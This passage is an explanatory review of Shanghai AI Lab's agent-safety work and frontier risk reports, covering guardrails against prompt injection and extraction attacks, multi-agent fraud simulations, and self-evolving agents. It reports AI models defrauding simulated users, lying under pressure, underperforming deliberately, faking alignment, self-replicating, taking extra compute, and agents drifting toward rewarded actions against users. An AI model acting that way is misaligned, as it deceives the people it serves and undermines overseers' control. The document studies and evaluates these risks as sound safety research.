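| Successful attacks on AgentSecurityBench | 90.4 | 85.2 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo | 77.2 | 36.1 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed on AgentDyn | 49.4 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 22.8 |
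| Accuracy in calling tools | 76.0 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

The safety gains are large, but the team's conclusion that the combined method guarantees general usefulness is too strong. The final agent called tools more accurately than the original, yet it completed less than half as many ordinary AgentDyn tasks. Part of this drop came before any safety data was added. Fine-tuning on ordinary tool-use data alone halved the AgentDojo and AgentDyn scores, so something in that data or the training recipe was itself harmful. Adding the safety data then lowered the AgentDyn score much further. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss, but it also doubled the success rate of attacks on AgentSecurityBench.

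### Checking an agent while it works

A guardrail can instead block what an agent does without changing its weights. In another test, AgentDoG 1.5 checked the full run of an OpenClaw agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer, just before the agent delivered its reply. On 260 attempts to extract hidden instructions and similar information, unsafe replies fell from 109 to 70, while two older guardrails stopped none. On 35 attacks from another benchmark, they fell from 33 to 15, about the same as with the older Llama Guard 3, which left 14. The team did not measure how often AgentDoG blocked harmless replies, which matters given its false alarms on ATBench. Because AgentDoG writes out its reasoning first, each verdict takes roughly eight to ten seconds at the speeds the team reports, compared with a fraction of a second for Llama Guard.

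A check before the agent replies is too late to stop an action it has already taken, such as sending money. The team chose this point because checking after every tool call would slow the agent down and because most agent software allows a check before the reply. They tested only cases in which the reply itself did the harm, and they recommend further checks and human approval for risky actions.

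Two other guardrails from the group check each action before it happens. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a guardrail on pairs of runs that are identical up to the risky step, where one agent acts safely and the other doesn't, so that it learns to judge the action rather than the general look of the situation. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it cut the success rate of attacks by 77.3% and lowered the agents' performance on their proper tasks by only 2.8 points. *ToolSafe* (2026) also returns the guardrail's feedback to the agent so that it can try something else. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and under attack the agents completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks, probably because an agent that recovers from a malicious instruction can continue its original task.

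## What is her part in the lab's frontier risk reports, and what does she say about AI risk?

Since 2025 Shao has helped lead Shanghai AI Lab's assessment of how close the most capable models are to causing severe, large-scale harm. The lab calls such dangers frontier risks and has published two technical reports on them. For the first, in July 2025, Shao and Chaochao Lu were the overall technical leads, responsible for technical direction and oversight. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, was scientific director and handled strategy and organisation. For the second, in February 2026, Shao and Xia Hu were the corresponding authors.

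### The 45-degree line and the two thresholds

Both reports start from the "AI-45° Law" that Zhou promotes. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) set it out in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*, whose four authors include Zhou but not Shao. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, AI development follows a 45-degree line if both improve at the same rate. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation, but argue that safety has fallen far behind.

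The law is a goal, despite its name. It can't be checked, because capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody could say whether a model is at 40 degrees or 50. The paper's two thresholds are more practical. The red line marks irreversible, catastrophic outcomes, such as AI that replicates itself autonomously or helps to develop weapons. The yellow line is an early warning. Models below it need only basic testing, while those past it need stricter checks and safeguards.

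In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which attaches rules to these thresholds. Developers may release a model in the green zone routinely, as long as they keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk. The lab can apply these rules to its own models, but can only recommend them to other developers such as OpenAI or Alibaba.

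The framework places the lines by examining three things about each danger: the deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model would need to be able to do). AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page sorts risks into four classes by threat source. Misuse comes from malicious people, and loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from mistakes by operators or models. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between AI and existing institutions.

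### Fraud as an example

In its first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab applied this analysis to fraud by groups of agents. The environment was a simulated social network where agents could post, send private messages and transfer pretend money. One Qwen model played all 100 ordinary users, and the model under test played ten fraudsters. The enabling capabilities were awareness of the situation and strategic planning. The team classed the threat source as systemic because the harm would arise from many agents interacting.

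Some of the results were:

| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded, out of 100 | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, cooperation switched off | 17 | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 17 | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 76.5% |
| o4-mini | 6 | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 0% |

Cooperation more than doubled the number of DeepSeek-R1's victims. The team also concluded that the danger grows with capability, but the evidence is mixed. The Llama models were weak and nearly harmless, but o4-mini, which came first or joint first on seven of the report's eleven capability tests, defrauded only six users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to take part, so the danger also depends on whether a model will take part, not only on its ability.

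Whether this was a systemic risk is also debatable. The team gave the fraudsters their malicious goal and let them decide only whether to cooperate, which looks more like misuse by someone running ten dishonest agents. Every victim was a language model, so the percentages can't be applied to people. The lab set no threshold for collusion, reasoning that a systemic risk depends on people and society as well as on the model.

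### "No red line crossed"

The report covers 18 models from seven developers, all available by 10 July 2025. Its main conclusion is that none of them had crossed a red line. By area, the results were:

| Area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security puzzles and simulated attacks | No model past the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, errors in laboratory protocols, refusals | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
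| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI R&D | Pretending to share the developers' aims during training | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, several yellow |
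| Collusion | Fraud by groups of agents | No threshold set |

The conclusion that no model crossed a red line is weaker than it sounds, because no model could have crossed the one for self-replication in the team's experiment. The team ran agents on a small cluster of machines and gave each model a safety score. Models scoring below 0.4, including Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, entered the yellow zone. The red line would be unauthorised copying that causes widespread disruption to digital infrastructure, which, according to the report, sandboxed tests can't evaluate.

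The label "uncontrolled AI R&D" is also misleading, because the test was about deception during training. The report lists systems that could automate AI research among the dangers it did not assess. The team also warns that it may not have drawn out the models' full abilities, and that in some areas it used benchmark scores instead of studying how much a model helps a real person do harm. The team was particularly worried that safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models.

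Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those tested, reviewed the report within weeks in *Import AI 422* (Clark, 2025). He found that it covers almost all the same risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test for, and he was reassured that researchers in both countries had settled on a common set. He was less impressed by the tests of deception. He thought the test of lying under pressure mostly measured sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the test of deliberate underperformance mostly measured how well a model follows prompts. If he is right, little evidence supports the report's result on scheming. He also noticed that the report does not test whether models follow Communist Party doctrine, which many Chinese companies check.

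Although the lab is state-backed, this report singles out Chinese models, citing DeepSeek-R1 for fraud and the Qwen family for self-replication. Outside evidence is consistent with this. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, both Concordia AI's monitor of 47 models and jailbreak research by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the safest or hardest to jailbreak. Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than Gemini and Grok.

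### The update of February 2026

In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed 13 newer models. They updated five risk areas but included no new tests of biology, chemistry or collusion. The abstract and summary table no longer assign zones, so readers can't directly compare the results with those from 2025.

The team tested cyber offence in 32 environments at four levels of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Liu and colleagues write that no model completed an attack from start to finish and that none got past an up-to-date firewall. Their table contradicts the firewall claim, because it gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each a score of 0.333 at that level, which under the scoring rule means one task solved out of three. The overall scores include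 those points. The text also mentions seven models while the table lists ten, so the team may have kept some conclusions from an earlier round of tests.

This version adds ways to reduce the risks. In one, an attacking agent spends five rounds looking for weaknesses in a test system while a defending agent repairs them. By the last round, the defender succeeded in 90% of cases without breaking the service. When the agents worked as a team instead, the service stopped working in up to 60% of cases.

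The best-known figure, a 62.36% cut in opinion shifts, comes from the work on persuasion. Ten new models changed another model's opinion in 82% to 99% of attempts. To make models harder to persuade, the team took 9,566 records of human behaviour and had GPT-4o add reasoning that explains how people resist persuasion. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on this material, then used reinforcement learning to reward each model for keeping its position on topics where it held a strong view.

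For the smaller Qwen model, the average shift in opinion fell from 3.56 to 1.34, which gives the 62.36% reduction. The 3.56 appears to be an error, since the eight values behind it average about 3.3, and the true reduction is closer to 60%. For the larger model, the reduction was 49%. Scores on general ability did not fall.

This method protects a model from being persuaded, but it does not stop a persuasive model from manipulating people, which is the more serious danger. The reward could also teach a model to resist good arguments, because it favours holding a position whether or not the other side is right.

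On deception, Liu and colleagues report that 1% to 5% of bad examples in the training data is enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. The examples needn't involve lying, since earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code or subtle factual errors could make it deceptive elsewhere. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* had already measured a loss of honesty at 1%. A developer could therefore introduce this fault by accident. Reducing the share of bad examples is necessary but not sufficient, because it improved honesty only slightly.

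### Agents that change themselves

Developers can at least inspect bad training data, but an agent that learns from its own experience produces much of its own data, and its behaviour may change after release. Shuai Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes of this kind "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Jing Shao and Dongrui Liu are the corresponding authors, and the title page gives Jing Shao's affiliation as Shanghai AI Lab.

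The paper describes an agent by four parts that can change: its language model, memory, tools and workflow (the way it organises a task). If θ stands for all four, each task updates them as follows:

θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and *r* is the feedback it received. Designers choose the update rule *f* to maximize the agent's performance over many tasks, which usually doesn't include safety. An update that helps the agent finish more tasks but makes it less likely to refuse a harmful one still counts as progress under the rule.

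The team tested each part separately:

- **Model.** They compared models before and after training on tasks that the models had generated themselves. Safety fell in every case. When they repeated one method for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps, the decline was gradual and cumulative. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites lost both habits.
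- **Memory.** A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. No one had changed the model's weights.
- **Tools.** Agents that wrote and reused their own tools introduced possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases. They failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time.
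- **Workflow.** The team let a program optimise the way several agents divided up their work, and reports misevolution here too.

The memory result is the most striking of these because a record of ordinary programming work contains nothing obviously harmful. A second memory experiment suggests how such changes happen. The team gave seven leading models a history of cases and the feedback each had received. In one example, a customer-service agent learned that refunds bring good ratings and began to offer them to people who hadn't asked. A medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the rewarded action over the user's or the business's interests in more than 60% of cases. However, the researchers wrote these histories by hand to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure doesn't show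 how often agents would go wrong with their own memories. A version with simulated conversations gave similar results on a smaller scale.

Version 1.5 of the risk report examined this problem again and found that reminding agents about safety gave only superficial protection. The team also followed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear sign that what the agents learned there made them less safe.

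### What Shao has said in public

Shao's public remarks are narrower than the lab's general statements. According to Concordia AI, she said at the Shanghai forum on 5 July 2024 that AI's risks would intensify in specific domains, such as scientific disciplines. Others on her panel focused on what future systems might do on their own. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about self-replication and self-improvement, and Dawn Song of Berkeley worried about agents that adopt dangerous subgoals such as seeking power. The panel agreed that existing alignment methods couldn't ensure safety.

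Speaking separately at the same event, Zhou warned of malicious use, risks to society as a whole and loss of control as technology approaches what he called "SuperAI". He proposed building systems that can reflect on their decisions. The reports Shao worked on adopt his 45-degree law, but she isn't reported as arguing for it at either of her appearances.

By September 2026 she was talking mostly about agents. Lü Qian of Yicai (2026), in *从“说错话”到“做错事”，AI安全焦点正在转移* ("From saying the wrong thing to doing the wrong thing, the focus of AI safety is shifting"), reported her figures from a forum in an article of 21 September:

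- Computer-use agents that met risky web links while working on a task fell for them 50% to 80% of the time. With guardrails, the rate was still 20% to 50%.
- For household robots, her team built more than 160 indoor scenes and tested more than 300 common hazards. Multimodal models failed about 40% of the time. Some recognised a danger in their reasoning and still did not act safely.
- In simulated financial fraud, success rose strongly with the capability of the model and with the length of the interaction.

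The 2025 fraud experiment supports her point about time. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, the number of victims rose from 13 to 18 out of 100 as the simulation went from 50 to 100 steps. In a network ten times as large, the share rose from 7.4% to 16.5%. Her point about capability fits the experiment less well, since o4-mini had six victims, although she may have had newer results.

Lü's article continues with a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Without strong safety constraints, a model may lose its original alignment after a few rounds. For example, a model allowed to save files only to a private online drive might start saving them to a public one. The passage doesn't repeat Shao's name, but it directly follows her remarks and matches the misevolution paper, so the warning is probably hers.

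According to the same passage, weaker open models took over more computing resources than Claude did in a test cluster because they weren't "clever enough". Lower capability can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models also stayed in the green zone in the lab's 2025 self-replication test, and most of them had lower capability scores than the Qwen models that didn't. Insufficient safety constraints, the explanation given in that report, fit the results better.

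Zhang Jie, another researcher at the lab, was more optimistic at the forum. He argued that people should treat an AI system as a black box, control its behaviour from outside and measure its risk with defences in place. Measured that way, he said, the risk is relatively low. Shao's figures give reason to doubt this, at least where the defence is a guardrail with which agents still fall for 20% to 50% of risky links.

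### Does the 2025 result still hold?

The statement that no model had crossed a red line covered 18 models released by July 2025, some of them in 2024, and can't safely be extended to the models of late 2026. It may have been too lenient on cyber offence even when it was made. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first models that could complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require ten years of experience, appeared in 2025. The findings may differ because the institute tested later models or got better performance out of the models it tested.

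Concordia AI's monitoring shows a rapid change since then. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the first results, reports that the highest risk index rose over a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The threshold is the monitor's own and isn't necessarily one of the lab's red lines. The monitor isn't fully independent of the lab, because Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and ran the biological and chemical tests for the 2025 report.

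In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework, according to Last Week in AI (2026). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a security test that summer in which OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Other developers then discovered similar incidents of their own. The low rating for cyber offence in 2025 is now out of date, and so is the February 2026 claim that models couldn't carry an attack through.

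Self-replication is harder to judge. Matias and Zhang also report that researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and adapt its strategy as it spread. This is far from the widespread disruption that defines the lab's red line, but the worm used models that anyone can download and that a developer can't withdraw once released. Concordia AI has since worked on this problem with the Chinese developer Z.AI in a separate framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).
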